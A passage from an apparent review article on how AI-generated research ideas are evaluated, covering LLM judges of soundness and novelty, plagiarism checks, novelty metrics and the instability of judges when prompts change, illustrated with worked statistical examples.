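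An LLM judge can compare methods, but rare mistakes add up when it checks each hypothesis against many papers. If it wrongly accepts one unrelated paper in a thousand and checks 60 papers per hypothesis, the chance of at least one false hit is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰, or 5.8%, which is the same as the hit rate Tao and colleagues report. Their judge's real error rate is unknown because they report no human check of the hits. They could estimate it by having the judge compare some hypotheses with papers on unrelated topics.

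A missing match is even harder to interpret. If no hospital tries dim red lamps within 30 months, the idea scores zero, whether or not the lamps would have prevented falls. If a widely cited trial closely matches the idea but finds that the lamps cause more falls, the idea still gets a high score. A match shows that somebody thought the idea worth pursuing, so it is better evidence of promise than of plausibility.

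Weighting by citations makes scores depend partly on how popular a topic is. Jiang scales citations across all ten topics together, so an idea in a popular topic can outscore an equally good one in a less popular topic. Scaling citations within each topic and year would help, but a good idea that nobody pursued would still score low.

### Telling sound plans from flawed ones

A plausible hypothesis can still come with a useless experiment. If the hospital installs red lamps in one ward and compares its falls with those in a ward of much younger patients, it will learn little about the lamps' effect. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs notice such flaws before anyone runs the experiment.

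Ho and colleagues turned 1,099 papers submitted to the ICLR machine-learning conference back into proposals by removing the results. Reviewers had scored 641 of the papers high for soundness and 458 low. The researchers left out papers with middling scores or too much disagreement among reviewers. Twelve LLMs then judged whether each proposal was sound.

With a standard prompt, the models passed an average of 92% of the sound proposals and 74% of the unsound ones. A stricter prompt, which told them to reject anything not clearly strong, cut these figures to 36% and 20%. The gap hardly changed, from 18 points to 16, so the strict prompt mostly made the models reject more proposals of both kinds. A laboratory that used it as a filter would raise the share of sound proposals from 58% to about 72%, but would reject nearly two-thirds of the sound ones.

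The reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models also passed 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

The published percentages also make it possible to work out how the researchers themselves did against the conference reviewers:

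| Who judged the 327 proposals | Passed, of 208 that reviewers found unsound | Passed, of 119 that reviewers found sound |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve LLMs, standard prompt (average) | 65% | 84% |
| Twelve LLMs, strict prompt (average) | 16% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, standard prompt | 27% | 56% |
| One researcher per proposal | 8% | 58% |

GPT-5.4 passed about as many sound proposals as the researchers did, but three times as many unsound ones. The researchers agreed with the reviewers on 260 of the 327 proposals, a Cohen's kappa of about 0.53. This agreement is encouraging for judging methods in advance, but leaving out the middling papers made agreement easier, and some researchers may have recognized a paper they had read. The models are also older than the leading models of late 2026.

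The models' leniency does not seem to come from remembering the papers from training. Models whose training data ended before 2026 passed 77% of the unsound proposals from 2026 papers, about the same as on the full set. The models also take the experiments into account. When Ho and colleagues inserted experiments that plainly did not fit the hypothesis into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. It missed subtler flaws much more often.

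## Novelty measured by searching earlier papers

Checking whether an idea is new requires finding the relevant earlier papers, but most raters spend little time looking. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources.

The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi used the system from the blind panel study to generate 36 of them on topics the experts knew well. The other 14 were showcase examples that developers had published: four proposals from the panel study and ten papers by the AI Scientist, the system for automating research. The experts compared each document's method with papers available by April 2024.

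| Score | Meaning, in short | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method matches one or two earlier papers step by step | 9 |
| 4 | Much of the method is a mix of two or three earlier works | 9 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match | 16 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance, mostly novel | 14 |
| 1 | Completely novel | 2 |

Gupta and Pruthi count a score of 4 or 5 as plagiarism, and they emailed the source papers' authors to check. These authors confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the documents, compared with 36% in the table. Gupta and Pruthi attribute the difference to authors they could not reach. But they also list 18 verified scores, six of them 3 or lower, so some authors may have rejected the claim of plagiarism instead. The 24% is the safer figure, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 37%.

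The experts did not search for the sources of human proposals in the same way, so the study can't show that LLMs copy more than people do. Similarity also doesn't prove copying, since a model could arrive at a published method independently, but the idea isn't novel in either case.

One document that received a 5 was a showcase proposal from the panel study, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", about estimating how confident an LLM is. Each part of its method matches part of a 2023 paper, under new names such as "resonance graph" for "weighted adjacency matrix". The 2023 paper's authors confirmed the match. The panel's reviewers had not noticed it. Si and colleagues report that the reviewers gave the proposal an average overall score of 6 out of 10.

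Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors on 480 proposals that GPT-4o had written by disguising one known paper each. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were given each proposal with its source, both recognized about 89% of the copies. Their detection rates fell to 51% and 69%, respectively, when they had to find the source themselves with the academic search engine Semantic Scholar. The commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin and the literature search system OpenScholar caught none of the 36 copies they were given. Every test proposal was a copy, so the test could not measure false alarms, and a detector that called everything plagiarized would have scored 100%.

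### Three comparisons called novelty

Suppose a small Finnish hospital has published a trial of red corridor lamps to prevent falls. A literature search would show that the hypothesis is old, but a rater who has never read the trial may call it new. Now suppose nobody has tried the lamps, and a model proposes them ten times in different words. All ten proposals are new compared with the literature, but they repeat the same idea.

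Researchers have used "novelty" to mean how different an idea is from published work, from what the rater knows, or from the model's other ideas. The last is better called diversity.

A rater who doesn't search can only compare an idea with what they remember. One reviewer in the panel study praised part of a proposal as "one that I have not heard of before", a judgment that depends partly on what the reviewer has read. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of knowing the one paper that anticipates an idea, the chance that three independent reviewers all miss it is 0.8³, or 51%. Unfamiliar names such as "resonance graph" make a miss even more likely.

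Giving raters the relevant papers should help, but they may still draw on other knowledge. In *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), two experts, who were its first two authors, classified 51 ideas as novel, moderately novel or not novel. They had a list of related papers but sometimes relied on their wider knowledge of the field, and their agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa. In a second round, they used only the listed papers and dropped the middle category, and kappa was 0.68. This is hardly an improvement, because two categories are easier to agree on than three. In four of the eight remaining disagreements, one expert had overlooked a detail in a paper, so raters can miss relevant details even with a short reading list.

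### How automatic checks search

The simplest automatic measure is embedding distance. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the distance is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the idea's embedding and that of any earlier paper. If the closest paper has a similarity of 0.85, the idea's novelty is 0.15. This takes little enough compute to run on a whole database, but the score does not show what the idea and the closest paper have in common.

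The Idea Novelty Checker, which Shahid and colleagues built, uses embeddings only to narrow the search:

1. **Collect candidates.** An LLM turns the idea into keywords and possible titles, and the program looks these up in Semantic Scholar. It also searches for passages that resemble the whole idea.
2. **Filter.** The program keeps the 100 papers with the most similar embeddings.
3. **Rerank.** An LLM picks the ten papers closest to the idea in application, purpose, method and evaluation.
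4. **Decide.** An LLM compares the idea with the ten titles and abstracts, guided by 15 examples that the experts had labeled. It answers "novel" or "not novel" and gives reasons.

An idea counts as novel if it differs from all ten papers in purpose, method or evaluation, combines them in a new way, or applies them in a new field. By this definition, an idea that copies a method but tests it in a new way is novel, though it would get a 5 on Gupta and Pruthi's scale.

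Shahid and colleagues report that their checker agrees with the experts about 13% better than the novelty check from the panel study's system. On the 32 test ideas, the accuracies were 81% and 78%, a difference of one idea. Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026), in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, later found that two purpose-built novelty evaluators did worse than their cheapest LLM judge with an ordinary prompt.

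The reranking step seems to matter more. On 58 ideas that were not novel, the full checker was right 90% of the time, but only 10% of the time when it used the ten papers with the most similar embeddings instead of the reranked ten. The two lists had about eight papers in common, so most of the verdicts probably depended on one or two papers. The test included no novel ideas, so it doesn't measure how often the full checker mistakenly rejects them.

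### LigBench's formula

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LigBench*, combine a search with an LLM's opinion. The LLM first rates the idea's novelty from 0 to 5. The program then retrieves related papers from Semantic Scholar and calculates

similarity = 0.6 × highest similarity + 0.4 × average similarity

similarity-based score = 5 × (1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−12 × (similarity − 0.72))))

novelty = 0.7 × similarity-based score + 0.3 × LLM's score

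The middle formula gives a lower score when similarity is higher. The score is 2.5 at a similarity of 0.72, which is close to the typical similarity in Wang and colleagues' collection of AI papers.

Suppose the LLM gives the red lamps a 4, and the search finds five papers with similarities of 0.85, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.60. Their average is 0.68, so the combined similarity is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.68 = 0.782. The similarity-based score is 1.61, and the final novelty score is 0.7 × 1.61 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.3.

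The same idea can get other scores if the search or the papers change:

| What the search returns | Novelty score |
|---|---|
| The five papers above | 2.3 |
| The same papers without the closest one | 3.4 |
| The five papers and five irrelevant ones (similarity 0.40) | 2.9 |
| An exact copy of the idea in place of the closest paper | 1.6 |

If the search misses one paper, the score rises by more than a point. The five irrelevant papers also raise the score because they lower the average similarity, even though the closest earlier work is the same. An idea that has already been published word for word still scores 1.6, mostly because the LLM rated it highly.

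Wang and colleagues chose the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 by comparing results with human novelty ratings. The correlation with those ratings was 0.65 for the LLM alone, 0.70 for similarity alone and 0.72 for the mixture, so the LLM adds little. The formula's midpoint, a similarity of 0.72, works only for text models whose similarities fall in a comparable range. The text model in Jiang's study of later papers gave nearly all AI texts similarities above 0.91, where the formula's similarity-based score is always below 0.5.

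### Counting different ideas

To measure diversity, Kumar and colleagues calculate an Idea Distinctness Index for the ideas a model proposes from one paper:

distinctness = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs of ideas

If three ideas have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, their distinctness is (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.4.

Claude 2's ideas were more distinct than GPT-4's and, in computer science and physics, more distinct than the authors' own plans. But the authors who rated the computer science ideas called 15% of Claude 2's "not novel", compared with 8% of GPT-4's, so a model whose ideas differ more from one another can still repeat published work more often.

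An average over pairs can also hide repetition. Suppose a model writes ten ideas, but they are five copies each of two ideas with a distinctness of 0.9. Of the 45 pairs, 25 contain two different ideas, so the index is 25 × 0.9 / 45 = 0.5. Ten separate ideas with a distinctness of 0.4 between every pair would score lower, at 0.4.

Counting duplicates avoids this problem. Si and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 4,000 short ideas on each topic and discarded any with a similarity above 0.8 to an earlier one. Only about 200 per topic were left, although they had listed the titles of previous ideas in the prompt and told the model not to repeat them. The share of new ideas fell with each batch until the total hardly grew. Gupta and Pruthi generated 500 ideas per topic with the same system and had 138 left after removing duplicates, so generating eight times as many ideas produced only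 about 45% more distinct ones.

The count of distinct ideas depends on the threshold for duplicates, which Si and colleagues chose by looking at sample pairs. A stricter definition of a duplicate would leave more ideas. The count also depends on the text model, which may treat two different methods for the same problem as one idea.

Gupta and Pruthi also compared the titles of LLM proposals with those of human papers on the same topics. The LLM titles had 0.76 times the spread of the human titles, measured as the average squared distance from the center of each group. Titles show only the general direction of a project, so this is weaker evidence than the duplicate count.

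### Testing a measure by changing the papers

Developers usually validate a novelty measure by comparing it with human ratings, which have their own problems. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, avoid human ratings by changing the collection of earlier papers and checking whether the score moves in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of a paper to the collection should lower that paper's novelty score.

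The evaluation used 100 papers on each of ten AI topics. The table gives the share of papers for which four measures changed in the correct direction, counting an unchanged score as a failure.

| Change to the earlier papers | Novelty should | Distance to closest paper | Word overlap | Claim by claim, with an LLM | AI Scientist's check (three topics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | Fall | 100% | 100% | 73% | 70% |
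| Add a paraphrase | Fall | 99% | 60% | 49% | 73% |
| Scatter a quarter of the paper's claims among other papers | Fall | 66% | 2% | 43% | 50% |
| Remove the papers it cites | Rise | 59% | 3% | 38% | 64% |

Word overlap fails as soon as the wording changes. Embedding distance handles paraphrases almost perfectly but has trouble when several papers each contain part of the idea. It is also less clear whether such an idea is novel, since combining known claims can itself be a contribution, as Liu and Zhai acknowledge.

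Real disputes were harder to detect than the artificial ones. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which a conference reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding the named paper to the collection lowered the embedding-distance score in only 25% of cases, because the score changes only if the added paper becomes the closest. The named paper was typically the eighth closest, which is a good reason to examine ten or twenty papers, as the Idea Novelty Checker does, instead of one.

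RAG-Novelty, in which an LLM rates a paper after a search, also did poorly in the tests, although it agreed best with conference reviewers. Its correlation with their ratings of technical novelty was 0.69, while no other measure exceeded 0.18. But its score fell for only 28% of papers when Liu and Zhai added an exact copy. When they replaced the search results with those for a random other paper, the correlation was still 0.68, so the search results had little effect on its ratings. The LLM was probably recognizing good papers from their titles and abstracts. In this sample, high novelty ratings coincided almost perfectly with acceptance, and the correlation disappeared among accepted papers alone.

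### Rejecting copies without rejecting new ideas

A useful check has to reject copies and also let new ideas through. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on both. An LLM disguised each of 95 recent papers as a new proposal in four ways, from a change of voice to a complete restructuring. Each check judged the resulting 380 proposals twice, once with the source paper among up to 20 earlier papers and once without it. Each check also judged 400 LLM-generated ideas that were absent from the earlier papers but partly appeared in later ones.

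| Novelty check | Copies rejected, source present | Copies rejected, source removed | Ideas rejected that later papers realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel study's system | 380 | 359 | 96% |
| AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 52% |
| Chain of Ideas | 368 | 31 | 4% |
| Word overlap | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The panel study's check caught every copy only because it rejected nearly everything. When the source paper was removed, the remaining papers were only on similar subjects, but the check treated them as the same idea. Gupta and Pruthi report that the same check was far too lenient in its original setting, where it discarded only about 1% of proposals. Liu and colleagues ran it with a newer LLM and a fixed list of papers. A check that works in one system may therefore need retesting whenever its model or search changes.

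Liu and colleagues' own method, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into two or three claims and has an LLM rate how fully earlier papers cover each one. A stronger LLM then reads these comparisons and decides whether the proposal is novel. It rejected 1.5% of the later-realized ideas when given the comparisons, but 11.8% when it saw only the eight most similar abstracts. Comparing individual claims seems to help with proposals that sound like earlier work but add something to it. However, ClaimNov's lead over Chain of Ideas is too small to be conclusive, and an LLM decided which ideas counted as later realized.

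### Papers the search never finds

In Liu and colleagues' test, the source was one of at most 20 papers, which made it easier to find. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition in which six teams searched 100,000 papers for the sources of 200 LLM-written papers, each made by merging two to four real ones. The best system ranked 85% of the sources in its top ten and 96% in its top hundred. It searched for each sentence separately, which worked better than searching for longer passages.

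Even this system would miss about 15% of the sources if an LLM then read only the top ten results. Sources for short ideas should be harder to find, since a full paper gives a search engine many more sentences to match. The test was also easier because the organizers favored papers with recognizable traces of their sources, and every source was in the collection. If the Finnish hospital described its red lamps only in a local report that no database includes, the idea would count as new under all of these checks.

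## Language models as judges of ideas

Most automatic novelty checks search for earlier papers and then have a language model decide whether an idea is new. Many evaluations skip the search and ask a model to score ideas or pick the better of two. LLM judges are cheap. A verdict from Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 1.5 cents in the main study below, while each review in the blind panel study cost $25.

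An LLM judge is useful only if its verdicts resemble those of experts and stay much the same when its instructions change slightly. Sternlicht and colleagues, whose test of two purpose-built novelty evaluators was mentioned earlier, examined both requirements.

### Novelty labels from conference reviews

Testing a novelty judge requires ideas whose novelty is already known. Sternlicht and colleagues took such ideas from papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR conference. The reviewers gave no novelty scores, but many commented on originality, so the researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to extract every sentence that described a contribution as new or not new. One reviewer wrote that a proposal was "extremely close to NEAT", an earlier method.

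A paper counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, the conference accepted it and its ratings were in the top tenth of its research area. Papers that met none of these conditions counted as less novel. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. A PhD student classified 50 of the extracted sentences without seeing the model's classifications, and agreed with the model on 47.

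The judges saw only each paper's abstract, without its results. This seems to have hidden little, because only one of the 47 sentences concerned something missing from the abstract. However, the labels also depend on ratings and acceptance, so they mix novelty with general quality, and a judge could do well just by recognizing good papers.

Sternlicht and colleagues also wanted to test the judges on machine-written ideas. For each novel paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote one idea in the same research area, in a single attempt and without access to the literature. They labeled all 154 ideas less novel, an assumption discussed below.

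The six judges, all older than the leading models of late 2026, were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. In the pointwise format, a judge decided three times whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference, and the majority answer was used. In the pairwise format, it compared a novel paper with a less novel idea from the same area. Because judges can favor whichever idea comes first, it made the comparison three times in each order. An even split counted as a tie.

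Sternlicht and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time: the instructions, the amount of reasoning, the format of the ideas, the number of votes, or whether the judge saw related papers. This shows the effect of each change alone but gives little evidence of how the changes combine.

### The sentence about reviewers

The standard prompt defined novelty at length and warned against giving credit for haphazard combinations of known methods. Two of the alternatives were much shorter. The "reviewer prompt" said that reviewers for a top AI conference had judged one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which one was novel. The "plain prompt" asked which idea was novel without mentioning reviewers.

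The table shows how often each judge picked the novel paper, with a tie counting as half. The last three columns cover pairs that include a machine-written idea.

| Judge | Two human papers, standard prompt | Standard prompt | Reviewer prompt | Plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 57% | 66% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82% | 72% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83% | 88% | 100% | 86% |
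| GPT-5.1 | 87% | 67% | 83% | 60% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 77% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85% | 81% | 95% | 46% |

When the sentence about reviewers was removed from the prompt, the share of pairs in which GPT-5.4 picked the human paper over the machine-written idea fell from 95% to 46%, excluding ties. If ties count as failures, as in the paper's main results, the drop is 52.6 points. Removing the sentence changed the model's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs. Without it, the model picked the human paper in about 41% of pairs and the machine-written idea in about 49%, and tied in the rest.

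This instability would matter even if some labels were wrong. Sternlicht and colleagues argue that when two prompts produce opposite verdicts on the same pair, at most one can be right. The questions in the two prompts do differ, because someone may find an idea novel and still expect reviewers to disagree. But that difference seems very unlikely to justify different answers for more than half of the pairs.

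The reviewer prompt produced the best results, but it may not have made the models better at judging novelty. If it had, they should also have improved on pairs of human papers, but their results there changed by only −0.3 to +1.3 points, compared with gains of 7 to 23 points on pairs with a machine-written idea. A simpler explanation is that mentioning a conference led the judges to look for the abstract that resembled a real conference paper. The large shifts remained after Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a common format to remove differences in style, but a common format does not hide differences in content, such as how specific a method is.

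Other changes helped some judges and hurt others. When the researchers deleted the warnings against trivial novelty from the pointwise prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5's macro-F1 rose by 12.7 points on the set with machine-written ideas, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 8.2. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, and F1 is high when the judge finds most of the ideas that belong in a category and adds few others. In the pairwise format, the same deletion hurt all six judges on machine-written ideas. Those ideas may more often combine familiar methods, the kind of trivial novelty the warnings described.

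The prompt can also determine which of two idea generators appears better. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas from Claude Opus 4.5 with ideas from the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Sonnet as the judge, Opus won 38% of the comparisons under the standard prompt and 67% under the reviewer prompt. Ties did not count as wins, so Sonnet's ideas may have won fewer than the remaining 62% under the standard prompt. Still, a developer who tried both prompts could report whichever result looked better. Across all the judges and both pairs of generators, changing the prompt reversed between 13% and 57% of verdicts.

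### More reading and more reasoning

Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether judges do better when given five abstracts of related papers for each idea. On pairs with a machine-written idea, the abstracts raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 by about 11 points each, with ties counted as half. They made almost no difference for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and the other two judges did slightly worse.

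To find out why, the researchers read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 had been right without the abstracts and wrong with them. In some, it had first judged that a paper combined two known concepts in a new way, but rated the combination as obvious after seeing one earlier paper on each concept. In others, it made the opposite error, first judging a machine-written idea to be a mix of familiar parts, then changing its verdict because none of the five abstracts contained the whole idea. The prompt may have encouraged this by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided. A judge that follows such a definition closely will treat anything the search missed as new.

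A more thorough search did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the web without limit, reached a macro-F1 of 0.78 on the set with machine-written ideas, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much. Because the two judges run on different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of searching.

Extra reasoning also helped little. Switching from high to low reasoning effort lowered a judge's performance by at most 7 points, and some judges performed better at low effort.

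### Was every machine-written idea less novel?

Sternlicht and colleagues label every machine-written idea as less novel than the human idea it is paired with. This assumption is reasonable on average because they compared some of the best-reviewed ICLR papers with a model's only attempt, though it could fail for some pairs. Reviewers in the panel study rated the LLM's ideas as more novel on average than the human ones, but that study compared an LLM's highest-ranked ideas with ordinary human ideas.

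They call it weak labeling because nobody had judged the machine-written ideas individually. To check the labels, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea was machine-written. Opus 4.6 had failed on 25 of these pairs, so those were the most likely to be mislabeled. The professor chose the human paper all 30 times and judged none of the machine-written ideas novel. The professor called one of them, about cause and effect between sounds, images and language, a "generic shallow combination" of known techniques.

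The professor's check is good evidence that most of the judge's errors were real errors and not the result of wrong labels. It found no wrong labels in 30 pairs, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share of wrong labels among such difficult pairs at about 10%. But this assumes the professor's verdicts were correct, and a second expert might have disagreed with some of them. The professor may also have recognized the machine-written abstracts by their style, in which case the check was not fully blind.

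### Scores that stay near the middle

Conference reviews can also provide finer labels than "novel" and "less novel". Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, built a benchmark called RINoBench from ICLR reviews of 2022 and 2023, when reviewers still gave numerical scores for technical and empirical novelty. They removed papers whose scores differed by more than one point, averaged the scores of the rest, and converted the averages to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained, with an average of 25 related papers each.

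Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026), in *Think-Probe-Respond*, tested six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 277 of these ideas. Opus 4.5 had the highest macro-F1, 17.1 out of 100, which is below the score of about 18.5 expected from picking one of the five scores at random.

That comparison is a little unfair, because macro-F1 gives the rare scores of 1 and 5 as much weight as the common ones, and the models, which mostly answered 3 or 4, hardly ever got those right. Their average distance from the correct score looks better, at between 0.8 and 1.0 points, but a judge that always answered 3 would be off by only 0.86 points on average. By either measure, the models' scores carried almost no information about how novel an idea was.

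The models' written reasons were much better than their scores, covering between 61% and 80% of the points the reviewers had made about what was new and what was known. The models could list an idea's overlaps with earlier work but did not turn the list into a score that matched the reviewers'. The scale may be part of the problem, because the reviewers never saw the five descriptions the models had to use. A model might follow those descriptions faithfully and still miss the converted score.

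Schopf and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the reviewers' score from the model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning, rather than using the score the model stated. The best result, with the fairly small open model Gemma 3 27B, was a macro-F1 of 25.2, which is well short of dependable. The classifier was trained on about 1,100 scored ideas, so some of the gain may come from learning how the converted scale works.

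Bao and colleagues found similar bunching with hypotheses. They gave three LLM judges, all now old models, the same definitions and scales as the thousands of scientists in their survey. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. The judges' scores clustered in the upper middle of the nine-point scale, while scientists often gave very low scores. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

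The judges also ordered the ideas differently from the scientists, which stretching their narrow range of scores would not fix. No judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any criterion. Deep Research did best overall. Giving the judges a persona based on the scientist's own ideas helped in most cases but made judgments of novelty less accurate.

### LLM judges rating LLM ideas

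Two of the judges in Bao and colleagues' study also scored the authors' own hypotheses, and both rated the LLMs' hypotheses as more novel. DeepSeek R1 gave the LLMs' hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' 6.20. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the averages were 6.67 and 4.36.

The judges may favor machine-written text, but the scientists did not rate the novelty of their own hypotheses, so there are no human ratings to compare the gap against. The background summary could also explain part of the gap. It came from the paper's introduction, which authors usually write to lead up to their own hypothesis. Even with that hypothesis removed, the summary may make it seem like the natural next step, and an LLM's hypothesis less expected.

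*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) did compare models' ideas with human ones, using research questions instead of hypotheses. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions that a model reconstructed from 746 recent computer science papers. Other models received the earlier work that had motivated a paper and proposed five questions of their own. LLM judges scored all the questions from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and whether they addressed a gap in the literature.

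The LLM judges rated the machine-written questions highly and preferred them to the authors' questions, especially when given both together. Human experts preferred the authors' questions.

The size of the judges' preference is hard to interpret, because Sinhahajari and colleagues compared the best of five machine-written questions with a single question from the authors. If all six questions were equally good and scored at random without ties, a machine-written question would still score highest in 5 out of 6 cases. The judges' disagreement with the experts is therefore more informative than a high win rate for the machine-written questions.

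The experts mainly complained that many of the machine-written questions were narrow or stayed too close to one source paper. The LLM judges' novelty scores often didn't reflect this. But when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges directly about narrowness, the judges' answers matched the experts' views of which questions were non-obvious. A judge may therefore do better when asked about a specific known weakness than about novelty in general.

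### A model trained on scientists' preferences

Instead of relying on a prompt, Bao and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. They started with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and trained it to give each hypothesis a score so that

probability that A is rated above B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the model predicts a 69% chance that the scientist will rate A higher. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' actual choices as probable as possible. Developers call this kind of model a reward model because they often use its scores to reward another model during training.

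On pairs it had not seen, the version trained on biology predicted the scientist's preference correctly 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. For social science, the figures were 64%, 62% and 67%. Prompted LLM judges that compared two hypotheses directly were correct 53% to 61% of the time, and their choices changed when Bao and colleagues rephrased the question in a logically equivalent way.

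Bao and colleagues compare their model's accuracy with 61% for human reviewers, but this does not show that the model judges hypotheses better than people do. The 61%, which comes from 26,731 conference submissions, is how often two reviewers of one paper and two reviewers of another agreed on which paper was better. Different people usually reviewed the two papers, so one harsh reviewer could reverse the order. The model's task was easier in this respect, because the same scientist had rated both hypotheses and any leniency would cancel out. A fairer comparison would have a second specialist rate the same pairs.

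The trained model's advantage over prompted judges is more convincing, because both evaluated the same hypotheses. This advantage suggests that scientists in a field share some preferences that a model can learn from examples. The model may also learn their prejudices, such as a dislike of unfamiliar topics.

### Newer judges that agree with experts

Newer evidence is more favorable. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three experts score 72 AI research ideas on six qualities, including two kinds of novelty. Averaged over the six, the correlation between experts was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59, and it matched or exceeded the agreement between experts on every quality except soundness. Weaker judges had lower correlations, down to 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B.

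These figures are rough because they come from only 72 ideas. A single correlation of 0.59 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.72, although averaging over six qualities narrows it somewhat. If 0.59 is the judge's average correlation with one expert at a time, the judge did as well as an expert. If it is the correlation with the three experts' average rating, the judge did worse, because a fourth expert who agreed with the others as well as they agreed with one another should reach about 0.67.

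GPT-6 Astra had also written all 72 ideas, so its agreement with experts could differ for ideas by people or other models. It could not have favored its own ideas over another model's, because the sample contained only its own.

Yu and colleagues tested a panel of three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) on 98 of the proposals from the blind panel study. The models' average originality score correlated with the reviewers' average novelty score at 0.36 or 0.38, depending on which model had shortened the proposals beforehand. Sonnet 4.6 alone did about as well as the panel, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone reached only 0.22.

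### Why the results differ

The three studies that report correlations relied on very different expert scores:

| Study | Judge | Experts per idea | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | o4-mini Deep Research and two others | Usually one | At most 0.35 |
| Yu and colleagues | Panel of three models | Two to four | 0.36 to 0.38 |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Three | 0.59 |

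Noise in the experts' scores explains part of the difference. As estimated earlier, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.64 with the panel study's novelty scores. Dividing the models' observed correlation of 0.37 by 0.64 gives an estimate of 0.57 for their correlation with noise-free expert scores. The true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1, because the reliability of the panel's scores is very uncertain.

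The same correction would raise the judges' scores in Bao and colleagues' study. If one scientist's rating is as unreliable as one reviewer's in the panel study, even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.51. The scientists may have been more consistent, since they were rating hypotheses about their own research. But some rated more leniently than others, which lowers a correlation calculated across all of them.

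Better models probably explain some of the rest. In the study by Liu and colleagues, stronger judges agreed more with the same experts on the same ideas. The 72 ideas may also have been easier to tell apart because they came from six different idea-generating systems. That would raise agreement among the experts as well as the judge's agreement with them.

None of this explains the reversals that Sternlicht and colleagues found, because noisy expert scores can make a good judge look bad but can't make its own judgments inconsistent. GPT-5.4 was among the more accurate of the six judges under the standard prompt, yet it was the least stable when the wording changed. GPT-6 Astra might be more stable, but Liu and colleagues did not vary its instructions in the same way, so its agreement with experts under one set of definitions may not carry over to another.

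As with human reviewers, averages are more reliable than single judgments, but they keep any error that all the scores share. Liu and colleagues scored about 190 ideas from each system. GPT-6 Astra gave the ideas from their best system an average of 4.18 out of 5 for importance, while Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same ideas 3.26. Both judges ranked this system first, so its lead is more believable than either number. But the change from 38% to 67% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared two generators was also a change in an average, so a large sample does not protect against a prompt that favors one generator.

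A developer comparing two systems could guard against this by repeating the comparison with several reasonable prompts and at least two judges, and reporting the full range of results. If the winner changes, the comparison has not shown which system is better. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's models agree across several prompts, the result is more trustworthy, although they could still both favor the same kind of writing.

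### The same idea in different words

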